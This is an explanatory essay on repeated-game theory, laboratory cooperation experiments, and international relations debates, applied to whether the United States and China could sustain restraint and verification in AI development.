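George Downs and David Rocke brought imperfect information into the study of arms races in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). They defined tacit bargaining as trying to change a rival's weapons policy through one's own, without negotiation. A state that cuts its arsenal to invite cooperation needs the rival to notice the cut and recognize its purpose, even though the cut could equally reflect a shortage of money. The state must also decide how large an apparent increase in the rival's arsenal it will ignore. A low threshold leads to races that neither side wanted, while a high one lets the rival build in secret. *A Prisoner's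 Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a similar problem in arms races generally, where states that are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions escalate to avoid being exploited.

### Experiments with noise

In laboratory experiments, people cope with noise better than tit-for-tat does. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas by computer, with a new partner for each game. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one move in eight. It told players when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

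Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. With a benefit of 3, the game has no cooperative equilibrium, and players cooperated in 32% of rounds towards the end of the session. With the larger benefits, they cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. The researchers then kept the benefit at 8 and varied the error rate.

| Moves reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation after a partner's first defection |
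|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% |

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a small amount of noise did not reduce cooperation, because players became much slower to retaliate. Many told the researchers they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. More noise did reduce cooperation, even though players remained lenient. FORRT's database of repeated studies lists a successful replication of the paper in 2016.

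Lenient strategies also did well. With a benefit of 8 from cooperation and one move in eight reversed, Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that tit for two tats earned 29.7 points per game against the mix of strategies that people used, compared with 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for permanent defection. Yet nearly a quarter of players seem to have defected permanently, and some of them tried cooperation so rarely that they had little chance to learn that it earned more points. The researchers also found that a player could have done slightly better by defecting on the first move and then playing tit for two tats. Nobody seems to have tried this, but a government with a staff of analysts might, as some entrants did in Axelrod's second tournament.

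In that experiment, both players saw the same moves. Rival powers usually have separate intelligence, and neither knows what the other has concluded. In theory this makes cooperation much harder. If A is sure that B is cooperating, A should dismiss any sign of defection as an error. But then B can defect safely. Theorists have found equilibria with some cooperation in this setting, but these require players to randomise in a carefully balanced way.

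*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) tested whether people find it harder to cooperate when they can't see each other's moves clearly. 206 subjects at New York University played games that had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. One group saw their partner's moves perfectly. In the other two groups, each player received a signal about their partner's move that was wrong 10% of the time. Players with public monitoring also saw the signal their partner received about them, while players with private monitoring did not.

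| | Perfect | Noisy and public | Noisy and private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

The first two rows cover the last four games of each session. Players with private monitoring cooperated as often as those who saw everything, which is surprising given the theory. The gap between public and private monitoring was statistically significant in the first round but not over all rounds. About a fifth of the players with private monitoring seem to have kept a running count of good and bad signals and defected only when the bad outnumbered the good. The final article, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019), confirms that players with noisy signals used more complex and more lenient strategies.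 *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2016) likewise estimated that a significant proportion of its subjects used generous tit-for-tat.

Talking can help too, although it makes no difference to rational players in a single prisoner's dilemma. In experiments co-run by Sebastian Fehrler of the University of Konstanz, cooperation under noisy monitoring was stable only when the students could communicate before every round. Communication made them more lenient and more forgiving, and they used it to share what they had privately observed. This lends some support to regular contact between rival governments. But a student who trusted the wrong partner lost only a few points, and no partner could end the game by winning one round heavily.

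### What the United States and China can observe

In AI, each government can learn more about the other's resources than about how it uses them. Anyone with access to a released model can test it. Trade and company records give some idea of chip purchases, though smuggling and resale make them incomplete. Satellites can photograph large data centres under construction, and the power supply such a site needs is difficult to hide. It is much harder to discover which models a company uses internally, how it trained them, or how much work it put into controlling them. A large data centre may be training a far more capable system or running an existing one for millions of customers.

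These signals are a poor way to check whether a rival is holding back. From chips and buildings, a country can learn something about the possible pace of its rival's development but almost nothing about its safety work. Released models are more informative, but they appear late, so a breach may be months old before the other side sees the result. Such delays weaken the threat of retaliation, a problem Fudenberg and Koh have analysed for AI races.

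Better verification could reduce the noise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each advanced AI chip so that its owner could prove how the chip had been used. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and would station observers in the factories that make the secure processors. It would also test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give it a 63% chance of finding at least one device from a batch of 1,000 altered ones. National intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres and other attempts to evade the system.

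This is a proposal, and Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial security designs would often be too weak for it. Governments would also worry about hidden back doors in any design that a rival had influenced. The system would detect some breaches better than others. Training a powerful model in secret would require tampering with many chips, but breaking rules on fine-tuning (training an existing model further) might take only a few, and copying a powerful model out of the system might take only one compromised device.

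Some uncertainty would therefore remain, and each government would have to decide which alarms to ignore. The alarm in the earlier example sounds in half of the periods with a breach and a tenth of those without one. If the rival commits a breach in 5% of periods, about four alarms in five will be false. If we set aside the effect on the rival's later behaviour, a government should ignore an alarm when missing a real breach would do less than 3.8 times as much harm as retaliating by mistake.

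A government can safely forgive an apparent breach only if it could survive leaving a real one unanswered. This condition is easy to meet with tariffs or a modest number of conventional weapons, because the injured side can respond next time. It would fail if one missed breach could give the rival a decisive and final advantage. A government that believed this would retaliate even when it thought the alarm was probably false. Tit for two tats, which means retaliating only after two defections in a row, would be useless to it, because the rival might never need to defect a second time. Rivals could make forgiveness safer by choosing limits that leave neither of them close to such an advantage, so that a hidden breach would gain only a small lead before the other side noticed.

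## When do people in experiments cooperate, if an equilibrium is not enough?

The folk theorem doesn't settle which equilibrium two rivals will reach. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) reviewed the laboratory evidence in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. They found that people mostly stop cooperating when no equilibrium supports it, but in many games where one does, most people still defect. They therefore rejected the assumption, often made by economists, that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it. People's choices depend partly on how much they would lose by cooperating with someone who defects.

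### Risk dominance

The equilibrium condition for grim trigger, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), applies to a player who is certain that the rival is also using grim trigger. Real players are rarely certain of this, so suppose each must choose between grim trigger and permanent defection without knowing the other's choice.

If the rival plays grim trigger, the totals are the ones behind the equilibrium condition, and the difference in favour of grim trigger is

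gain = R/(1 − δ) − [T + δP/(1 − δ)] = (R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P).

If the rival always defects, a player using grim trigger gets S in the first round and P from then on, while a defector gets P throughout. Grim trigger therefore costs

loss = P − S.

One strategy is risk dominant over another if it does better against a rival who is equally likely to play either. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1988 to predict which of two equilibria players would choose. Here, grim trigger is risk dominant if the gain is at least as large as the loss, which means that (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S. Rearranging gives

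δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the equilibrium condition. At δ = 0.55, cooperation is an equilibrium because two grim-trigger players get 6.7 each, while a player who always defects against grim trigger gets 6.2. But if the rival is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger averages 3.9 and always defecting averages 4.2.

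Unlike the equilibrium condition, the risk-dominance condition depends on S, the payoff for cooperating alone. If S falls from 0 to −10, the equilibrium threshold stays at 0.5, while the risk-dominance threshold rises to about 0.87.

Players need not think that the odds are even, so it is also useful to know how confident a player must be that the rival will cooperate. Cooperating is worthwhile if that confidence is at least

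loss/(loss + gain).

The basin of attraction of permanent defection is the range of beliefs about the other player for which defecting gives a higher expected payoff than cooperating. Its size is the confidence a player needs that the other will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. With the usual payoffs, the required confidence is 69% at δ = 0.55 but only 6% at δ = 0.9. Cooperation is risk dominant when the required confidence is 50% or less.

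The calculation considers only two of the infinitely many strategies in a repeated game. Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat makes no difference, because the two behave identically against a permanent defector. Spagnolo and Blonski used this kind of comparison in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* to argue that cooperation is often implausible even when it is an equilibrium.

### Six versions of the same game

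Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether people learn to cooperate as they gain experience. They had 266 New York University undergraduates play anonymously by computer. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability of 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the session. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new partner for each.

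T was 50 points, P was 25, S was 12, and R was 32, 40 or 48. Each point was worth 0.6 cents. These payoffs give the following thresholds for the discount factor.

| R | Cooperation is an equilibrium from | Cooperation is risk dominant from |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The three values of R and the two chances of continuing combined to make six versions of the game. The last two columns below show how often students cooperated in the first round of a game.

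| Chance of another round | R | Equilibrium? | Risk dominant? | Confidence needed | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No | No | Never enough | 34% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | Yes | No | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | Yes | No | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 16% | 57% | 85% |

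In their first game, the students responded only loosely to the incentives. When R was 40, they cooperated less when the game was more likely to continue. Across all the games, however, cooperation generally rose as the required confidence fell, with one small reversal between 81% and 72%.

Cooperation rates in the different versions of the game diverged as the students gained experience. In the version with no cooperative equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in the earliest games to about 6% in games that began after 110 rounds of play. It fell from 31% to 22% where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and rose from 47% to 71% where cooperation was risk dominant.

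Even risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, students cooperated less in the last game than in the first. Cooperation reached a high level in every session only when R was 48 and the chance of continuing was 3/4. Failing the risk-dominance test therefore predicted defection better than passing it predicted cooperation.

Sessions with identical rules could also end with very different levels of cooperation, partly because students learned from the partners they happened to meet. In the pooled data from many experiments, a player whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open with it in the next game, usually against someone else. A previous game of 15 rounds instead of 5 added another 6 points. If people start out close to the level of confidence at which cooperation is worthwhile,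 a few early encounters can decide whether the group comes to cooperate.

### Pooled evidence and later tests

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the same stricter threshold from a set of axioms and tested it in an experiment. They chose some payoff changes for which the two thresholds gave different predictions, and in those cases cooperation followed the stricter one. In one version, with payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, defecting alone was worth 2 and cooperating alone was worth −8. Cooperation was very low in this version, where the chance of continuing was 0.75, well above the equilibrium threshold of 0.5 but below the risk-dominance threshold of 0.9.

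Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey combined 15 studies, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices in total. Nearly three-quarters of the subjects came from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette had co-written, so they checked that their main results also held in other researchers' data. The figures below show how often people cooperated in the first round.

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
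|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The gap is only slightly wider for risk dominance than for equilibrium, because most games pass both tests or fail both. The games that pass only the equilibrium test are more informative. People cooperated in them about as rarely as in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

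Cooperation rates still vary widely among games that pass both tests. In two games with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, 86% of players cooperated in the first round of their seventh match in one game, compared with 35% or fewer in the other. The main difference was the loss from cooperating alone, about ten times larger in the second game. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player had to believe there was about a 5% chance that the rival would cooperate in the first game, and about a 35% chance in the second. Risk dominance is a yes-or-no test, so it misses this difference, which the size of the basin captures.

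*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2023) tested the explanation as well as the correlation by varying the number of players who all had to cooperate. Someone who is 80% confident that each of three others will cooperate, and treats their choices as independent, is only 51% confident that all three will. Adding players should therefore make cooperation harder even if each person's incentives stay the same, and it did. When the researchers lowered the temptation to defect by enough to offset the extra uncertainty, experienced players behaved much as they had in the smaller groups. When the group size changed halfway through a session, players gradually adjusted to the new size. Learning algorithms of the kind that companies use to set prices also reproduced the main patterns.

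The experimenters then let people exchange free-form messages before playing a version of the game in which sustained cooperation had been below 1%, and it rose to 80%. The basin of attraction had predicted the original result well, but it was little help in predicting how people would play once they could discuss their intentions. Messages did not produce lasting cooperation when cooperation was not an equilibrium. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) has since proposed a separate critical discount factor for players who can talk first. These findings suggest that contact between rival governments would help most where cooperation could be stable but each side doubts the other, and less where one side simply gains by cheating.

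Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked subjects to estimate what the other player would do. Their estimates were generally accurate, although beliefs about the other player's overall strategy varied a good deal from person to person. *Facing the Grim Truth* removed uncertainty about the rival by having people play against robots that used grim trigger. Some subjects still made mistakes, and some had a persistent bias towards cooperating, so this uncertainty can't explain everything people do.

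Concern for others also matters. In the experiments in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* (2024), groups made up entirely of prosocial people sustained high cooperation. Earlier research had mostly attributed cooperation in repeated games to self-interest. In their review of the field, Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) conclude that theory is good at predicting when people cooperate, but not which strategies they use.

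### Fear of attack between armed rivals

Risk dominance also changes the theory of deterrence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, show that more weapons may not make peace safer when each side is slightly unsure what the other will do. The usual argument for deterrence, which resembles grim trigger, is that more weapons would make a war worse and so give each side less reason to start one.

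In their model, published in final form in 2010, two groups decide in each period whether to stay peaceful or attack. Peace lasts until the first attack, which starts a war. A side does best in that war if it attacks alone, worse if both attack at once, and worst if it is caught by surprise. Each side has two possible reasons to attack. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, and the preemptive motive is the loss avoided by attacking a rival who is about to attack. These motives correspond roughly to greed and fear in the one-round games described earlier.

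If both sides know exactly how much peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last as long as it is worth at least as much as a successful surprise attack. Chassang and Padró i Miquel then suppose that each side estimates the value of peace with a small private error, and attacks if its estimate falls below some threshold. A side whose estimate is right at the threshold thinks its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be above or below it, so it must choose as though the rival were equally likely to stay peaceful or attack. This justifies the even odds in the definition of risk dominance, which can look arbitrary. The result holds even when the errors are so small that the two sides almost never misjudge each other.

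For equally armed sides, peace then survives only if

value of peace − value of striking first > value of simultaneous war − value of being surprised.

The numbers below are invented to show how weapons affect the two sides of this condition. Lasting peace is worth 100 in every row.

| | Strike first | Simultaneous war | Surprised | Left side | Right side | Peace survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
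| Few weapons | 80 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| More weapons | 75 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 30 | No |
| Nuclear arsenals | 5 | 2 | 0 | 95 | 2 | Yes |

More weapons make every kind of war worse, so they always weaken the predatory motive. In the second row, however, they do the most harm to a side that is taken by surprise, and the fear of being surprised outweighs the extra deterrence. In the third row, war is so destructive that it hardly matters who starts it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel use this to explain why many people credit nuclear weapons with helping to keep the Cold War from turning into open war, but blame the spread of semi-automatic rifles for fuelling civil wars in Africa. Their model fits both views, though they do not test it against data on wars.

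In this model, stability depends on whether a new weapon increases the penalty for attacking second. An AI system that could disable an unprepared rival's forces, but was much less effective against a rival already attacking, would therefore be destabilising even if it also made war worse for its owner.

Unequal strength can help keep the peace. When one side is much stronger, it has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side gains little by striking first, so both have less reason to strike preemptively. But the stronger side is also more tempted to attack, so the weaker one must keep enough weapons to deter it. In a related article on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that a stronger country may be more tempted to attack if it acquires defences that limit retaliation. On this account, a moderate lead in military power could be safer than exact equality,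 but a lead that left the other side unable to respond would not be.

The same reasoning applies to an outsider's promise to stop a war after some delay. If the two sides know exactly what peace is worth, the promise makes war more likely because it shortens the punishment for starting one. But if each side fears a surprise attack, the promise can make peace more likely by limiting what the victim would lose.

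*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) also finds that making conflict more damaging does not always make it less likely. When conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, each side becomes more aggressive if it expects aggression from the other. Otherwise, expecting aggression makes a side more inclined to back down.

### From students to governments

The experiments isolate the effect of incentives, which is almost impossible to do with states. But undergraduates playing for small sums differ from governments in ways that could bias any comparison.

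Some students cooperate because they care about the other player or feel uncomfortable about cheating. Officials who feel bound to put their own country first may have much weaker feelings of this kind towards a rival power, so states would probably cooperate less readily than the students do. Officials also have analysts to help them avoid mistakes, which would lead them to cooperate more when it benefits their country and less when it doesn't.

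The stakes were tiny: in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, a student who cooperated with a permanent defector lost 13 points, or about 8 cents. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves all the thresholds unchanged, and the scale of payoffs made no significant difference within the range that laboratories have used. But a government facing a large loss may be more cautious, and might want far more confidence before it cooperates. This too would make the experiments overstate cooperation. High stakes also give governments good reason to talk and to check on each other, which most of these students couldn't do, and to that extent the experiments understate what states could achieve.

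Because the students played many rematches, their results may overstate how strongly incentives affect states. The survey's estimates for one set of payoffs show how much experience mattered.

| Chance of another round | First game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 20% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 81% |

A much longer shadow of the future raised cooperation by only 13 percentage points in the first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. A rivalry between two great powers is like a single game with many rounds, and they can't practise first on a series of similar opponents. The results for experienced players therefore probably overstate how often states would cooperate in good conditions and how often they would defect in bad ones. Governments may also hold less accurate beliefs about each other than the students did. The games ended at random, so they don't show the collapse in cooperation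 that experimenters often see when players know which round is last.

The most serious difference is that these students did not risk ruin, whereas a state that held back while its rival raced might lose far more than any of them could. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile for a player who is only 6% confident that the rival will cooperate too. If a player who cooperates alone in the first round loses 100 points instead of earning nothing, the required confidence rises to 86%, even though the equilibrium condition is the same. Experiments with small losses will therefore overstate how much governments would cooperate when they think a single mistake could be disastrous.

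## Do states behave as repeated-game theory says?

Governments keep many agreements to lower tariffs, limit some weapons and coordinate exchange rates, even though no higher authority can force them to. Political scientists call this lack of a higher authority anarchy. In the mid-1980s several American scholars used repeated games to explain why states cooperate anyway, an approach that became known as neoliberal institutionalism. They agreed with the older realist school that states in anarchy look after their own interests, but thought realists had exaggerated how much this limits cooperation.

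### What institutions add

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that cooperation in the world economy could outlast American dominance, which he thought was fading. After 1945 the United States had been strong enough to set up and support the main economic institutions, a position known as hegemony. Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony, in which each state's selfish policies happen to suit the others and governments have nothing to negotiate. He saw cooperation as a reaction to conflict, because governments cooperate only when their policies would otherwise get in each other's way.

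Keohane's answer relied on international regimes, the principles, rules and procedures that governments come to expect each other to follow in a particular area, such as trade. He argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so they can survive in conditions where nobody could have set them up.

Regimes can be useful without punishing anyone. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) summarises the benefits Keohane saw in them. They give governments more information about what others are doing, which makes breaches easier to spot and a good reputation worth having. Their rules clarify what counts as a breach. They also bring the same governments together regularly and link issues, so a state that cheats on one matter may lose cooperation on others.

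The grim-trigger formula shows why linkage can help. With the usual payoffs, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. If the same two states also face a second issue, where the temptation is 4 and the other payoffs are the same, cooperation on that issue requires only 0.33. When a breach on either issue ends cooperation on both, a state that cheats does best by defecting on both at once, and deterring that requires a discount factor of at least 3/7, or about 0.43. At a discount factor of 0.45, cooperation on the first issue would fail by itself but survive if linked to the second.

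In 1985 the journal *World Politics* devoted an issue to these ideas. Its introduction, Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, named three things that affect whether states cooperate: the payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players. Governments can change all three to some extent. A state that buys defensive weapons, for example, gains less from a surprise attack and gives its rival less to fear. But a state that limits its own ability to exploit others may also make itself easier to exploit.

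Axelrod and Keohane explained in the closing essay why the number of players matters. In a large group, it can be hard to tell who cheated or to punish the cheat without hurting everyone else, and each member would rather leave the punishing to others. These problems are much smaller between two great powers.

Oye also set limits on the theory. If both sides prefer an arms race to arms control, they are in a game called Deadlock, and reciprocity will not help because they have no common interest to protect. A series of dealings counts as a repeated game only if each round leaves the payoffs of later rounds largely unchanged. Annual military budgets roughly meet this condition, but a surprise attack when attackers have the advantage does not, because it changes what both sides can do afterwards. Oye thought such an attack had many of the features of a game played once. Axelrod and Keohane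 likewise listed regular stakes among the conditions that make the shadow of the future effective, along with long time horizons, reliable information and quick feedback. The stakes in a race for a decisive advantage would be very irregular.

### Relative gains

The realist Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that the institutionalists had misunderstood anarchy. They had focused on cheating, but a state may refuse an agreement even if everyone would keep it. In a passage quoted by Lieshout, Grieco argues that states will forgo even large gains if their partners would gain more. A partner may later become an enemy, and a state's security depends on its strength compared with others.

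Grieco expressed this in a formula. If V is a state's own payoff and W is its partner's, the state values the outcome at

U = V − k(W − V),

where k measures how much it cares about the gap. Suppose a technology agreement would bring country A 4 and country B 7, and no agreement would bring both nothing. If k is 0, A values the deal at 4 and signs. If k is 1, A values it at 1 and still signs. If k is 2, A values it at −2 and refuses, although it would have been better off in absolute terms. The deal fails once k exceeds 4/3.

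In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula leaves R and P unchanged because both players get the same payoff in those cases. But a player who defects alone now also gains from being ahead, and one who cooperates alone also loses from being behind.

| Weight on the gap (k) | T | S | Cooperation is an equilibrium from | Cooperation is risk dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
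| 1 | 10 | −5 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 15 | −10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Both thresholds approach 1 as k rises. A concern for relative gains can also change the type of game. In Clifton's stag hunt, where T is 2 and R is 3, any k above 1/2 raises T above R and turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Grieco's point can therefore be expressed in the institutionalists' own terms, but it makes their conditions harder to meet. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) notes that liberals cannot use a simple repeated game to dismiss the realist worry, because it shows only that cooperation is beneficial in the long run.

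In 1991 Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. The agreement between A and B shows why. Suppose A cares only about its position relative to the average of all other states. If B is the only other state, signing leaves A 3 points behind. If there is also one outsider, which gains nothing, B and the outsider gain an average of 3.5 points, and A comes out half a point ahead. With three outsiders, A comes out 2.25 points ahead. A state that refuses every unequal bargain would also fall behind the states that accept them.

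In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, also disputed the effect of adding states, arguing that the existing analysis relied on inaccurate assumptions. The example above depends heavily on its use of an average, which treats every other state as an equal threat. A government that worries mainly about one rival is close to the two-state case. Washington and Beijing seem to be in that position on AI, even though many other countries use and build it.

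It is also unclear how often relative gains have blocked agreements. Grieco studied trade talks between the United States and the European Community, and Michael Mastanduno studied American policy towards Japan. Both found governments bargaining hard for an advantage. But Fearon thinks there is little evidence that these governments feared military threats or economic extortion. They may have worried only about the future of their own high-technology firms, which is a concern about absolute welfare. These cases involved allies, so they are not a strong test of how military rivals behave.

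### When gains can become force

Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, showed why states might worry about relative gains even if they care only about what they themselves end up with. In his model, a partner's larger gain matters if the partner can later use it to win a war and the losses from fighting are small enough to make war worthwhile.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, A and B each hold 50, and the winner of a war would take everything. Each would have an even chance of winning but would suffer losses from the fighting, so neither attacks. The technology agreement would raise A's holdings to 54 and B's to 57, but it would also raise B's chance of winning to 60%. B could then expect 60% of the combined 111, or 66.6, minus its losses from the fighting.

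| | Cost of war to each side | B's payoff from attacking | B's payoff from peace | Does B attack? | A's payoff if it signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning is 60% | 20 | 46.6 | 57 | No | 54 |
| B's chance of winning is 60% | 5 | 61.6 | 57 | Yes | 39.4 |
| B is certain to win | 20 | 91 | 57 | Yes | −20 |

Without the agreement, A would have 50. It should therefore sign if the losses from war are 20 and refuse if they are 5, although its preferences are the same in both cases. Powell used this result to reconcile the two schools. States can behave as institutionalists expect when the losses from war are too high for force to be used, and they behave as realists expect when those losses are low. Grieco called the model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for caring about relative gains.

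Cooperation is hard to sustain in Powell's framework when one side has a decisive advantage, as the last row shows. The advantage makes victory nearly certain, and it may also keep the winner's losses small, because a rival that can't resist can't do much damage. In the example, B would hold back only if its losses from war exceeded 54, which is everything A owns. No ordinary gain from cooperation could compensate A for that risk. Even two governments that didn't care about status or dislike each other would then have good reason to watch the gap between them closely. The gap would matter much less if the weaker side could still inflict terrible damage.

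Fearon calls this a commitment problem. B would like to promise not to use its new strength against A, but nothing forces B to keep the promise once it is stronger. Tit-for-tat doesn't solve this problem, since the agreement itself weakens A's ability to retaliate. For example, when two factions in a civil war agree to share power, the one that controls the state can destroy or permanently weaken the other with a single betrayal, leaving nobody able to punish it.

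The two states could avoid the problem by dividing the gains so that their relative strength did not change. In the example, B could hand over 1.5, leaving each side with 5.5. Fearon criticises realists for not explaining why states would fail to do this. The states might disagree about the terms, or they might be so cautious and so unsure who would gain more that they prefer no deal. Such uncertainty is easy to imagine in AI, where neither side can predict how far a given limit on chips or training would set it back. Dividing the gains would be even harder if only one side could hold the advantage.

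### Bargaining in the shadow of the future

Even states that could enforce an agreement must first settle its terms, and they usually want different ones. An arms treaty could set its limits at many levels, some better for one side and some for the other. In Fearon's model, two states bargain over the terms and then enforce them through a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The enforcement stage is close to the grim-trigger calculation, but it runs in continuous time and includes a detection lag, Δ, the time between a breach and the rival's response. Let r be the rate at which states discount the future, a the payoff per year from cheating, z a state's payoff per year from the agreement, and c its cost per year when both defect. The state will keep the agreement if

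rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

This is the earlier condition in another form. The discount factor over the detection lag, e^(−rΔ), must be at least (a − z)/(a + c), which matches (T − R)/(T − P). A slow response therefore has the same effect as impatience. With the usual payoffs as annual amounts and r at 10%, restraint can survive a detection lag of almost seven years. If the temptation payoff is 100 instead of 5, the longest tolerable lag is about eleven weeks.

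In the bargaining stage, each state holds out for its preferred agreement until one gives in. Suppose the better agreement is worth 1 a year more to a state than the worse one, and each state loses 5 a year, compared with the worse agreement, while they bargain. At a discount rate of 10%, the better agreement is worth an extra 10 in total. A state breaks even by waiting if its rival concedes at a rate of 0.5 a year, because 0.5 × 10 equals the 5 a year it loses. If both states concede at this rate, their combined rate is 1 a year, so the average delay is one year.

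At a discount rate of 2%, the better terms are worth an extra 50, because the winner gives much more weight to future years. Both sides therefore hold out longer, and the average delay rises to five years. The table uses the same numbers and sets a, the payoff from cheating, at 2.

| Discount rate | Average delay before agreement | Longest detection lag at which the loser of the bargaining would keep the agreement |
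|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 12.5 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 63 years |

A longer shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. The predicted delays are for the model's slowest type of equilibrium, and in others one side is likely to concede at once. Agreement can also be delayed when states don't know how well their rival can manage without one, because a state that can manage shows this by holding out. When states can propose many compromises instead of choosing between two packages, the theory doesn't clearly show whether patience delays agreement.

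Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union expected to face each other for a long time, so the simpler theory suggests they should have improved verification and limited their weapons. But the Soviets refused inspections they thought would be used for spying. Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Partly for this reason, the two countries spent heavily on an arms race.

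But the American government also thought it could get better terms by waiting. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He supported the Open Skies proposal for mutual aerial inspection mainly to deflect public pressure for arms control while the United States was doing well in the arms race. Matthew Evangelista, who studied the same negotiations, concluded that American officials preferred an unlimited race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon accepts that this could be true of the arms talks alone, but he sees the wider Cold War as a costly contest over terms.

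The two sides reached agreements when both could check compliance. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere covered tests that each side could detect from a distance, and each could resume testing if the other did. Reconnaissance satellites later allowed them to negotiate limits on missiles and missile defences in SALT I, the arms control agreements of 1972. The hardest arguments in those talks were about which weapons to count and how many each side could keep.

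Fearon did not test his claim statistically, and he acknowledges that governments' discount rates are very hard to measure. His broad comparison offers some support. Border disputes, where a settlement would last, often drag on for decades, while governments quickly agree on short joint interventions in currency markets. But borders also matter more to voters and are harder to compromise over, so the contrast could have other causes.

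If he is right, a permanent limit on AI could be especially hard to negotiate. The leading side would want to preserve its lead, the other would want time to catch up, and each might think that waiting would improve its position. A temporary limit would leave less to fight over. But if waiting might give one side a decisive advantage, delay would be much more dangerous than in the model, where each state's costs stay the same until one concedes.

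### Do rivals answer in kind?

States comply with most of the agreements they sign, even without an enforcer, but this may be because the agreements require little of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states choose agreements shallow enough to be easy to enforce. Fearon makes the related point that studies of negotiations will find few problems with cheating, because governments seldom negotiate seriously over limits that they expect the other side to break.

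Studying everyday behaviour avoids some of this bias. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman examined relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. They used events data, in which researchers use news reports to record what each government did to another, then score each action on a scale from hostile to cooperative. Adding up the scores for each period gives six series, one for each country's behaviour towards each of the other two.

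Goldstein and Freeman then estimated how far each series depended on its own past and on the past of the others. In a much simplified form with two countries,
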